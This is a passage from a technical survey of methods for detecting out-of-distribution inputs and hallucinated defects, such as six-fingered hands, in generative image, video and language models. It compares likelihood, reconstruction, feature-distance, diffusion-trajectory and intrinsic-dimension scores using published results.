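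High likelihood can also be misleading for a geometric reason. Take a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, where every coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance r from the origin, its density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the origin is the most probable point. But the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(d−1), and the probability of landing at that distance is proportional to the product:

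r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2)

This is largest at r = √(d − 1), which is almost exactly √d when d is large. The squared distance from the origin has mean d and variance 2d, so the distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

With d = 3,072, nearly all samples are therefore between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical sample, yet in practice no sample lands near it. Similarly, a plain grey picture could have a higher density than any photograph without ever appearing in a photo collection.

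This led some researchers to replace likelihood with typicality. The typical set for n independent draws from a distribution contains the sequences whose average −log p is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the expected value of −log p. A typicality detector for single images flags an image if its −log p is much higher or lower than the average for the training images.

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The origin is highly atypical in its distance from zero but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for almost all Gaussian samples. They add that a point at distance √d has an atypical average, but this is true only of some such points, such as (1, 1, …, 1), whose average of 1 is 55 standard deviations too high. Most other points at that distance pass both tests. An extra finger could similarly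 leave an image's total likelihood within the normal range, and a typicality test would then miss it.

### Overlapping distributions or a wrong model

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats detection as a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data are consistent with a given distribution. Such tests normally use many samples, but a detector must judge a single object x. It computes a statistic φ(x), such as the log-likelihood, and flags x if the value falls in a rejection region.

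There is a proof that no test based on a statistic such as a model's likelihood works against every alternative distribution, even with perfect knowledge of the normal one. If the statistic doesn't fully identify the object, some other distribution produces the same values with the same frequencies. The test then flags objects from that distribution no more often than normal ones. For example, a model of a fair die gives every face probability 1/6, so a die that always lands on 3 produces the same likelihoods under that model as a fair die.

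The typicality explanation for why likelihood fails on real images assumes that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images but occupy a region of negligible total probability. Zhang and colleagues point out two awkward consequences of this assumption. No detector can separate the two distributions perfectly if they overlap, and a wrong model of the normal data can detect outliers better than a correct one.

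Li and colleagues give an example of the second consequence. The normal data are Gaussian with mean 0 and the abnormal data have mean 2, both with variance 1. A correct model ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A model centred far to the left fits the normal data very poorly, but it ranks points by how far right they are, which gives an AUROC of 92%, the best possible.

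Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the distributions don't overlap, since nobody would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 images, however many they drew. A perfect model would then give every house number a likelihood of zero, so the observed failures must come from errors in the trained models. They report such failures even in a model with good samples and a good likelihood on held-out data.

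The same reasoning applies to six-fingered hands if every reference hand has five fingers. A perfect model would give six-fingered hands zero probability, so it would detect them all and never generate one. A generator that produces them assigns them too much probability, which makes its likelihood an unreliable detector, and a second model trained on the same photographs may well have the same error. If the reference set includes photographs of people with six fingers on a hand, the reference and generated distributions overlap, and even a perfect model can't separate them completely.

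### Better generators are not always better detectors

Li and colleagues tested whether improving the generative model improves detection. They trained several sizes of RealNVP, an older type of flow, on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 as the abnormal data. The flows with the worst likelihoods on faces were poor detectors, but the AUROC didn't rise steadily as the likelihood improved and eventually fell.

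They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. They scored each image by its diffusion loss, which measures how well the model predicts noise added to the image and approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on the surface patterns in Textures. Both datasets come from outside ImageNet, so neither result directly measures how the score responds to a malformed object.

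Li and colleagues argue that these methods compute the wrong quantity. Deciding whether an input is abnormal requires comparing its probability under the distribution of normal data with its probability under the distribution of abnormal data, and a model of normal data provides only the first. Their example is a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model of the breeds will treat every dog as suspicious. A detector meant to find other animals should model only the categories "dog" and "cat".

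For hands, the equivalent would be to model the finger count alone, but someone must first decide that it matters.

### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues' method, SITN ("Signal in the Noise"), does not use likelihood. It uses a continuous normalising flow, in which a network defines a smooth, reversible path from noise to image. The network trains on mixtures of an image and random noise, and learns the direction from the noise to the image. Following the path backwards turns any image into a noise vector of the same size.

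If the flow is perfect, normal images become samples of standard Gaussian noise. All the coordinates of such a sample are independent draws from the same bell curve. This makes a goodness-of-fit test possible with just one image, because its 3,072 coordinates can serve as 3,072 separate observations. The test has five steps:

1. Run the flow backwards to get the image's noise vector.
2. Sort the coordinates and compare them with a standard bell curve using the Anderson-Darling statistic, which rises if their mean, spread or shape is wrong.
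3. Compute the noise vector's power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency. Divide the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The result is close to 1 for pure noise and higher if the noise contains patterns.
4. Convert both statistics to ranks among the values for held-out normal images.
5. Use the higher of the two ranks as the score.

Calibration requires only normal images and lets the user fix the false alarm rate in advance. It does not limit the share of abnormal images the detector misses, and Bomatter and colleagues expect a poorer flow to miss more of them.

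The table compares SITN with likelihood, typicality and DoSE, which checks whether the likelihood and its two components all have usual values. The figures are AUROCs:

| Normal data | Abnormal data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 10.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 49.6% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
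| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 17.9% | 65.6% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

SITN also had the best average over 19 degradations of CIFAR-10 photographs, at 85%, compared with 78% for DoSE and 59% for likelihood. Its weakest results were 60% for low contrast and 64% for fog.

The harder comparison between CIFAR-10 and faces also shows that resolution can greatly affect such tests. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to the size of the CIFAR-10 images. They cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 99.9% when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, but only 50.2% when its developers shrank the larger ones.

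A known weakness of SITN is that it can flag ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large uniform backgrounds, because the flow often fails to turn those areas into proper noise.

The argument for the method also has a gap. Bomatter and colleagues reason that low-probability images correspond to atypical noise, but a region of noise space can have very low probability even if each point in it looks ordinary. For example, only about one noise vector in three million has a first coordinate between 0.5 and 0.500001, yet those vectors would still pass both tests. Only an experiment can settle whether six-fingered hands correspond to noise with unusual statistics, and the published tests used images from other datasets and degraded images.

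SITN is especially poorly suited to checking the output of its own flow. If the flow turns a sample of Gaussian noise into a six-fingered hand, running it backwards recovers the same noise, apart from small numerical errors. The image will usually pass the test because that noise was drawn from a Gaussian. The test could single out defective hands only if they happened to come from unusual noise. Real photographs could even score worse than defective generated images, because the flow converts photographs into noise imperfectly.

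### Removing information and repairing the image

Reconstruction methods start from the idea that a model trained on normal objects will reproduce abnormal ones poorly. The obvious risk is that the model learns to copy whatever it receives. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SR-OOD*, try to prevent this by removing part of the information first:

1. Damage the image by lowering its resolution or blacking out a rectangle.
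2. Repair it with a network that has learned to undo this kind of damage on normal images. The network includes a generator from the StyleGAN family.
3. Compare the repaired image with the original. A large difference suggests that the original was abnormal.

In their illustration, a network trained on faces receives a damaged picture of an apple and produces a face with similar colours. The AUROCs below compare the two kinds of repair with plain reconstruction, where the network sees the whole image:

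| Normal data | Abnormal data | Plain reconstruction | Filling in a rectangle | Restoring resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 70.0% | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 74.8% | 74.3% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 74.6% | 75.9% | 92.7% |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Celebrity faces | The same faces upside down | 95.9% | 95.8% | 90.2% |

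Sun and colleagues conclude that a harder task makes the network learn more about meaning. The results for restoring resolution mostly support this, but filling in a rectangle clearly beat plain reconstruction only for house numbers. Restoring resolution did worst on upside-down faces, which are the closest of these tests to a structural defect because all the parts are familiar. Even so, turning a face upside down changes nearly every pixel, whereas a sixth finger affects a small area. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that abnormal images close in meaning to the normal ones remain difficult to detect.

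The way of measuring the difference matters as much as the repair. Replacing LPIPS with a pixel-by-pixel comparison lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 94.6% to 26.9%. LPIPS compares the images' features in a pretrained network such as VGG or AlexNet. These networks are image classifiers, so the method again depends on what a classifier's features record. But LPIPS compares feature maps, which keep track of position, so it avoids the loss of information caused by pooling.

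A six-fingered hand can escape detection at each step. Lowering the resolution may leave six finger-shaped blobs, which a good repair network will turn into six sharp fingers. A black rectangle may miss the extra finger or cover only its tip, leaving a stump for the network to complete. If the rectangle covers the whole finger, the network may fill the space with background, but the detector still has to measure the missing finger as a difference between the two images. Removing more of the image makes the defect less likely to survive, but it also gives the network more freedom to change the pose of a normal hand, which raises the scores of normal images.

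Diffusion models can perform the repair too. The detector adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and measures how much the image has changed. Li and colleagues tried this with the Diffusion Transformer, using the noise levels of steps 49, 98 and 147 out of 249. The model often restored images from the Textures dataset accurately, although it wasn't trained on that dataset. A detector that relies on poor reconstruction can therefore miss abnormal images.

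A generator used to repair its own output may also repeat its defects. If it tends to draw a sixth finger on hands in a certain pose, it may draw one again when it repairs such a hand. The repaired image then matches the original, so the defect gets a low score. A separate repair model would help only if it didn't have the same tendency.

### Perplexity and feature distance for generated text

A language model provides a natural test of whether a generator can judge its own output. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text:

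perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If every token has probability 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean that the model found the text more predictable.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single error. Suppose a 25-token summary contains one wrong name, to which the model gives probability 0.02, where the right name would have had 0.5. The error raises the perplexity by only about 14%. The increase may be smaller in practice, because a model usually writes a wrong name only when it gives that name a fairly high probability.

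Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied a model trained to summarise BBC news. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". The perplexities of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts overlapped heavily.

They compared perplexity with a version of the Mahalanobis score. It averages the model's last-layer features over all the tokens of the summary, then measures the distance to a single Gaussian distribution fitted to the reference summaries from the training data. A "relative" version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to summaries of general web text. The AUROCs for detecting summaries of texts from other sources were:

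| Source of the text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| 38 other news publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Casual chats | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Feature distances can therefore work very well for a change of domain. They were weaker in a similar test on translation. Every score was at or below chance on legal texts, which shared much of their vocabulary with the training data.

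A score that detects unfamiliar sources can still be poor at detecting bad summaries. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For summaries of BBC articles, τ was 0.256 for perplexity but only 0.053 for the relative Mahalanobis score. When they mixed all four sources, τ for the relative Mahalanobis score rose to 0.385, above perplexity's 0.300. Much of this rise probably occurred because the model summarised unfamiliar sources less well, so recognising the source helped to predict quality.

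Summaries of casual chats were an exception, with τ at 0.314 for the relative Mahalanobis score and 0.068 for perplexity. Ren and colleagues suggest that very poor summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look quite different from good ones. Such failures are much more obvious than one wrong name in an otherwise sound summary.

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, examined what happens when a translation system discards the sentences that a detector flags. They set the threshold to remove about 20% of familiar sentences and measured the remaining translations with BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation. When the unfamiliar sentences came from technical fields such as medicine, the results were as follows (the share that MSP removed is calculated from the paper's averages):

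| Detector | AUROC for unfamiliar sentences | Unfamiliar sentences removed | Change in overall BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 78% | 62.7% | −0.7 |
| MSP, averaged over tokens | 79% | about 46% | −4.1 |
| Likelihood of the translation | 73% | 24.2% | +4.7 |

The Mahalanobis score removed 62.7% of the unfamiliar sentences, but the average quality of the remaining translations fell slightly. Likelihood removed only 24.2% but raised average quality the most, because it discarded more of the poor translations. The comparison somewhat favours likelihood, since Darrin and colleagues gave the translation model extra training only for that detector.

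They also propose a score that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. It detected unfamiliar technical sentences better than the other three, with an AUROC of 85%, but raised BLEU by only 1.9.

Detection was harder with BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model not specifically trained on German. When Darrin and colleagues asked it to translate into English, the Mahalanobis score separated German sentences from those in familiar languages with an AUROC of 66%, while the likelihood of the translation had an AUROC of 54%.

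## Detectors that use signals from the generation process

Scores based on likelihood or reconstruction are computed from the finished image. A diffusion model also produces intermediate results on the way to that image, and several recent detectors check these for instability. They assume that defective hands develop more erratically during generation than well-formed ones.

### How a diffusion model builds an image

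During training, the model learns from real images mixed with random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the real image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε. Rearranging the formula turns that prediction into an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · predicted noise) / √ᾱ_t

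Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.9 and the network predicts noise of 0.5 there. The estimate for that pixel is (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8, or 0.75.

To generate an image, the sampler works in the opposite direction:

1. Start with pure noise.
2. Predict the noise in the current image and compute x̂₀.
3. Move part of the way towards x̂₀. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, typically 40 to 1,000 times.

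Each step therefore produces its own prediction of the final image. Early predictions are blurry because the best estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The predictions become sharp in later steps.

### Mode interpolation

Aithal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some hallucinations arise from "mode interpolation", in which the sampler stops between two clusters (modes) of training data.

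An example with two clusters shows the mechanism. Suppose each training example is a single number, either −1 or +1, with equal probability. After adding noise with standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the original number from a noisy value x is tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 1, a noisy value of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.10, because the original could easily be either number. At σ = 0.1, the same value gives an estimate of 1.00. At that noise level, the best estimate rises almost vertically near zero, from −0.96 at x = −0.02 to +0.96 at x = 0.02.

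Neural networks have difficulty learning such jumps. Suppose the network instead learns a straight line from −1 at x = −0.25 to +1 at x = 0.25. A sample at 0.1 then gets an estimate of 0.4. If this is the last step, the model outputs 0.4, which never occurs in the training data.

Aithal and colleagues observed this after training a diffusion model on 50,000 values clustered around 1, 2 and 3. They drew 100 million samples, and some fell in the empty regions between clusters. Such samples became rarer when they used more training data or more sampling steps, or moved the third cluster from 3 to 4. The samples disappeared when they replaced the network's estimate with the mathematically correct one, which is good evidence for the explanation in one dimension. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

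The evidence for images is less direct. One of their datasets consists of simple drawings with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, each in its own column. About 5% of the generated drawings contained the same shape twice. A drawing with two squares is not the average of two valid drawings, so any interpolation must take place in the network's internal features. They plotted these features in two dimensions and found the drawings with two squares between those with a square near the top and those with one near the bottom, but such plots can distort distances.

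For hands, the argument is mostly an analogy between an extra square and an extra finger. But the model still produced extra fingers after training on photographs of whole hands against a white background. This weakens the rival explanation that models draw hands badly because photographs often show them small or partly hidden.

### Trajectory variance

Near the boundary between two clusters, a small movement of the sample can change the predicted final image a lot. Aithal and colleagues therefore measure how much the prediction varies between steps T₁ and T₂:

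Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|) · Σ_t (x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ − mean of x̂₀ over these steps)²

For example, if a good sample's last four predictions are 0.98, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.01, their variance is 0.000125. If a sample is stuck between clusters and its predictions are 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the variance is 0.0325, which is 260 times as high. For images, the detector averages the variance over the pixels. It flags samples with high variance as suspicious.

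The filter worked very well on the artificial data and less well on hands:

| Data | Steps used | Defective samples removed | Sound samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | last 15 | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | last 20 | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | not specified | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from about 130 images, 40 of which had the wrong number of fingers. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 65% to 90%.

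Even if its results are taken at face value, the filter would discard more sound images than defective ones. In one setting of the generator that Fu and colleagues built, 13% of the hands had the wrong number of fingers. If the filter worked equally well there, it would remove 104 of the 130 defective hands in a batch of 1,000, but also 165 sound ones. The share of defective hands would fall to 3.6%.

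### Changing the starting noise

Trajectory variance follows a single run of the sampler. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, asked what happens to the finished image when the starting noise changes slightly. Their measure, local manifold instability (LMI), requires a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so that the same start always leads to the same image:

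1. Take the starting noise that produced the image.
2. Make 32 copies and add a small random change of standard deviation β to each.
3. Generate an image from every copy.
4. Add up the variance of all the pixels across the 32 images.

If a hand is at a boundary in the model's output, small changes at the start of generation could add, remove or merge fingers, and the LMI will be high.

An uncorrupted image can also have a high LMI if the generator allows large but legitimate changes, such as a wider spread of the fingers. To separate these cases, Sobieski and colleagues used the local intrinsic dimension (LID), which *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* describes as the number of local factors of variation. If a hand can only rotate, open and change in brightness, its LID is 3, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

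The two quantities are related by the approximation

LMI ≈ β² · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_LID²)

where each σ measures how strongly the generator stretches a change in the noise along one of these directions. A sound hand with 10 directions, each with σ = 3, has an LMI of 90β². A defective hand with 15 directions, each with σ = 2, has an LMI of only 60β². LMI would rank the sound hand as more suspicious, whereas LID would rank them correctly. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations involve such extra directions, for instance a finger count that can vary.

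A diffusion model can be used to estimate how many independent directions an image can change in while remaining valid. The detector adds a little noise to the finished image, has the network predict that noise, and measures the total squared error. Suppose all valid images lie on a flat d-dimensional surface in an n-dimensional space. An ideal network can identify noise that moves the image off the surface, because no valid image is there, but not noise along the surface, because the result is another valid image. It therefore misses d components of the noise, each with variance 1, so the expected squared error is d.

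With a real network, the result is not a whole number, and it rises whenever the network predicts noise poorly. The calculation is closely related to the diffusion loss that Li and colleagues used as an approximate likelihood score. The LID filter uses the error at one small, carefully chosen noise level, so its success may depend as much on that choice as on the geometric interpretation.

### The test on 128 generated hands

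Sobieski and colleagues compared the three filters on 128 images of hands generated by a diffusion model, which was trained on the same collection of photographs that Aithal and colleagues used. Two machine learning researchers labeled the images after looking at 128 real photographs, which include unusual poses that a person could mistake for defects. The comparison uses only one researcher's labels.

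LID separated defective hands from sound ones best, by a clear margin, and LMI was slightly better than trajectory variance. The results on other generated images were much weaker. The AUROCs were:

| Generated images | Trajectory variance | LMI | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 55% | 66% | 57% |
| Human faces | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| Handwritten digits | 60% | 67% | 66% |
| Simple shapes | 58% | 59% | 61% |

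None of these filters would be useful on its own at such levels. By AUROC, LMI matched or beat LID on three of the four datasets, although Sobieski and colleagues describe LID as better in almost all cases. LID was best or tied for best on all four by area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a filter puts defective images at the very top of its ranking.

The figure for simple shapes also conflicts with the earlier study. A filter that removes 95% of defective samples and keeps 95% of sound ones must have an AUROC of at least 90%, but trajectory variance reached only 58% on a similar task in the newer test. The two experiments used different networks and numbers of sampling steps, and they defined defects differently. Aithal and colleagues counted repeated shapes as defects, whereas Sobieski and colleagues counted shapes in the wrong column and drawings with more than three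 objects.

All these figures are better than they would be in practice, because Sobieski and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the images they were evaluating. These settings were the start and end steps for trajectory variance and the noise level for LID. The best interval for trajectory variance was 0.05 to 0.1 for human faces but 0.9 to 0.95 for animal faces, on a scale where 0 is the finished image and 1 is pure noise. Someone with a new dataset and no labels would probably not guess the best interval.

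Such a search can raise the best AUROC by chance alone. The annotators marked 37 of the 128 ordinary generated hands (about 29%) as defective. With that split, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. As a rough estimate, the best of 20 independent useless settings would average about 61%. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it isn't negligible.

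Trajectory variance came last on hands even though the search gave it more chances to score well by luck. A 40-step run offers 780 possible pairs of start and end steps, but only about 40 noise levels for LID. The search therefore doesn't easily explain the ranking on hands, which makes that ranking more credible than the absolute scores.

### Lowering the dimension during generation

An intervention gives better evidence that LID has something to do with defects. Sobieski and colleagues developed a method called Intrinsic Quenching, which shifts the noisy image during a few late sampling steps in the direction that lowers its estimated LID. They compared it with several other methods, including Dynamic Guidance, which steers each step towards the class that a separate classifier considers most probable. The shares of images that annotators marked as defective were:

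| Generated images | Ordinary sampling | Dynamic Guidance | Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% | 29.7% | 9.0% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3% | 23.6% | 10.2% |
| Simple shapes | 25.8% | 27.3% | 9.4% |

Lowering the LID removed more than two thirds of the defects in hands. In a different type of model, based on flow matching, defects fell similarly, from 43.8% to 7.8%. The reduction for animal faces was within the margin of error.

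The Dynamic Guidance column is relevant to classifier-based scores, although the experiment didn't test those scores as detectors. Dynamic Guidance steers generation towards the most probable class, which should make the classifier more confident. This steering reduced defects in digits, where a malformed digit often resembles no class or two classes at once, but it didn't reduce defects in hands, as one would expect if the classifier's confidence contains little information about the fingers.

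FID would also have been misleading. On hands, it rose from 16.3 to 16.6, which normally indicates worse images, but the annotators preferred the corrected hands by a wide margin.

The evaluation has some weaknesses. The annotators didn't know which method had produced which image, but each method's images always appeared in the same position on the screen, so the annotators could have learned to favour one position. Sobieski and colleagues also chose the number of images per dataset based partly on their own impression of how much better their method was.

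The approach was less successful with Stable Diffusion XL, a large general-purpose model. Sobieski and colleagues prompted it for 64 close-up photographs of a hand, and annotators found defects in 77.1% of the ordinary results and 53.1% of the corrected ones. No single group of settings worked for every image. The researchers also point out that a normal hand in front of an intricate background can have the same LID as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one. Likelihood has a similar problem, since the background can affect it more than the defect does. The background's effect on LID probably limits the LID filter on varied images too.

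### Disagreement between seeds

Another approach runs the generator several times on the same task, using a different random seed for the noise each time, and measures how much the results differ. When noise is the generator's only input, different seeds are supposed to give different pictures, so disagreement is informative only when something other than the noise determines what the output should be.

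Video world models meet this condition. They predict the next frames of a scene from the previous frames and an action, such as moving a game paddle left. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. The model sometimes replaced the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from its training data, ignored the action, or made the ball in Pong jump back into play after a point.

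They tested three predictors of such errors. The model works with compressed codes instead of pixels, so each predictor operates on the code ẑ for the next frame:

- **Round-trip residual.** Decode ẑ into a picture, encode the picture again and measure the distance from ẑ.
- **Flow instability.** Measure how much the prediction of the clean code changes during the second half of the denoising steps. This is close to trajectory variance.
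- **Seed variance.** Predict the next code several times with the same past frames and action but different noise, and compute the variance.

All three signals rose when a lot was moving, even if the prediction was correct. Hansen and Wang corrected for this by dividing each signal by the typical change from one frame to the next. For example, a raw value of 0.6 in a fast game where codes typically change by 0.3 becomes 2, while a raw value of 0.2 in a slow scene where they change by 0.05 becomes 4. After the correction, the slow scene looks more suspicious than the fast game, even though its raw value was lower.

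On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, all three corrected predictors tended to rise with the actual error of the predicted video. They were also high in situations rare in the training data, which supports the conclusion that gaps in the data cause many of the failures. Retraining with more weight on under-represented tasks reduced these failures.

The actual error in this test is the difference between the prediction and what the simulator did. A predictor can track this error well on average and still miss a brief, local violation, such as one jump of a small ball. Seed variance also mixes error with legitimate randomness. If a game places the next object at random, a perfect model's predictions of its position should vary across seeds.

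The round-trip residual may miss some corruptions in the maze example. If the encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar maze into a familiar one, the familiar maze may pass through a second round trip unchanged. The residual would then be small even though all the walls are wrong. Hansen and Wang expect corrupted layouts to raise the residual, and their results suggest that this often happens, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

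### Errors that a model makes every time

The maze is an instance of a general problem. All these signals measure instability, and a model can be wrong in a stable way.

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a hand with part of it blacked out and fills in the gap 20 times. The real hand has five fingers, and a share p of the completed pictures show six. The mean squared error of the finger count is p, but its variance is p(1 − p):

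| Share of runs with six fingers | Mean squared error | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Once more than half of the runs are wrong, the variance across runs falls as the error rate rises, so by this measure a model that always draws a sixth finger appears as reliable as one that never does.

The same can happen within a single run. In the example with clusters at −1 and +1, trajectory variance detects a sample at 0.4 because the model's prediction is steep there. But if the model had mistakenly learned a third cluster at 0, its predictions near 0 would settle on 0 and the trajectory would look normal. A memorised defect would probably also pass the LID filter used by Sobieski and colleagues, who cite evidence that images a model has memorised have unusually low LID.

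A model could acquire such a cluster by being trained on other models' output. When Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, the share of defective drawings grew rapidly. Filtering each model's output by trajectory variance slowed this growth, so the filter still caught some of the defects. But once defective drawings are common in the training data, the model is less likely to produce them with high trajectory variance.

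In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of the objection for inverse problems, where a method must recover an image from incomplete measurements, as in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The measurement is y = f(x) + e, where x is the true image, f describes the scanner and e is noise of limited size. Several realistic images may fit the same measurement. Iagaru and colleagues call these images the feasible set, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of them.

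Suppose two realistic brain images, one with a lesion and one without, fit the same scan and lie 10 units apart. A generative model produces 20 reconstructions of the scan, all within 1 unit of each other. The first reconstruction must be at least 5 units from one of the two images, since the images are 10 units apart. The other 19 are within 1 unit of the first, so all 20 are at least 4 units from that image. If that image is the correct one, the close agreement between the reconstructions is misleading.

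The general theorem covers any method, regardless of model type, whose reconstructions are realistic and fit the measurement. If the reconstructions also lie within a distance η of each other, and η is less than half the diameter of the feasible set, then there is a feasible image on which the method hallucinates a detail of size η. A related result extends this to methods whose reconstructions barely respond to noise in the measurement, so training a network to ignore such noise doesn't prevent these hallucinations.

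Checking the reconstruction against the scan doesn't reveal hallucinated details either. Iagaru and colleagues prove that when a method fits its measurements, any detail it hallucinates changes those measurements by no more than twice the noise limit. They cite a study of accelerated MRI in which 95.7% of the scans had image quality at least as good as standard scans, but 84.8% contained new artefacts.

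The theorem covers hallucinations that are realistic but untrue, such as an image of a healthy brain in place of a diseased one. A six-fingered hand in an image generated from pure noise is a different kind of error, since the hand is unrealistic and the image has no true original to compare with. So although the theorem shows that agreement between reconstructions doesn't guarantee they are correct, it doesn't show that trajectory variance or LID must miss extra fingers.

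Iagaru and colleagues also propose a warning signal that does not depend on whether the model's reconstructions agree with one another. They search a collection of reference images for those that could have produced a given measurement, then find the largest distance between any two. A large distance means that serious errors are possible, even if the reconstructions are consistent. The estimate can be too low if the collection is small, but it approaches the true maximum as the collection grows. The distance must also be sensitive to the relevant detail, so they measure it within small regions of the image.

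### Access and computing cost

The methods differ greatly in what they need and how much computation they add. The costs for LMI and LID below assume the 40-step sampler and the 32 noise samples from the test on hands:

| Signal | What it requires | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory variance | The model's prediction at each step | Almost none if the sampler saves the predictions |
| LMI | The starting noise and a sampler without fresh noise | 32 more images, or 1,280 runs of the network |
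| LID | The network and the finished image | 32 runs of the network, compared with 40 to generate the image |
| Seed variance | The same input and a choice of seeds | One more prediction per additional seed |
| Diameter of the feasible set | A description of the measurement process and many reference images | Comparisons between reference images, but no runs of the generator |

Intrinsic Quenching needs more compute than the LID filter because it also computes gradients at several steps. On hands, it increased the time per run from 2.8 to 19.0 seconds. Using two noise samples instead of 32 reduced this to 3.9 seconds but raised the share of defective hands from 9.0% to 13.5%.

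Sobieski and colleagues compared their filters only with trajectory variance, not with ODIN, Mahalanobis or any other classifier-based score. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that signals from the generation process detect extra fingers better than classifier-based scores do.

Classifier-based scores need only the finished image, which is a practical advantage because many commercial image generators don't give users access to the network, the starting noise or the intermediate predictions. Trajectory variance and LID can both work from a finished image by adding noise to it again, so a user could compute them with a different diffusion model whose weights are public. The score would then measure how stable the image is under that second model, which may not have the same weaknesses as the generator that made the image.

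## Defects labelled by people, and detectors built to find them

Most defects in images break no precisely stated rule, unlike a carbon atom with five bonds. Even the rule that a hand has five fingers is hard to apply when two are hidden, and no formula describes a plausible reflection or a properly built chair. Many researchers therefore ask people to mark the defects in generated images, then train a network on the marks. This addresses a main weakness of classifier-based scores, because training now rewards features that separate defective hands from sound ones.

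### What annotators mark

The simplest approach is to mark only where a defect is. For *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks* (2023), experts outlined the flawed areas in 10,168 images from ten image synthesis tasks. Labelling took about a minute per image, or roughly 170 hours in total. In pictures of people, the marks clustered around the head, neck, hands and feet. The dataset, which later papers call PAL4VST, has no defect categories, so it doesn't distinguish a sixth finger from a smeared one.

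In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) had annotators draw a box for each defect and label it "local" or "global". A local defect is a badly drawn face, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot. A global defect is a missing or extra one of these parts, and its box goes around the whole person because a missing arm has no location. Fingers are not on the list of parts, so a six-fingered hand counts as a badly drawn hand.

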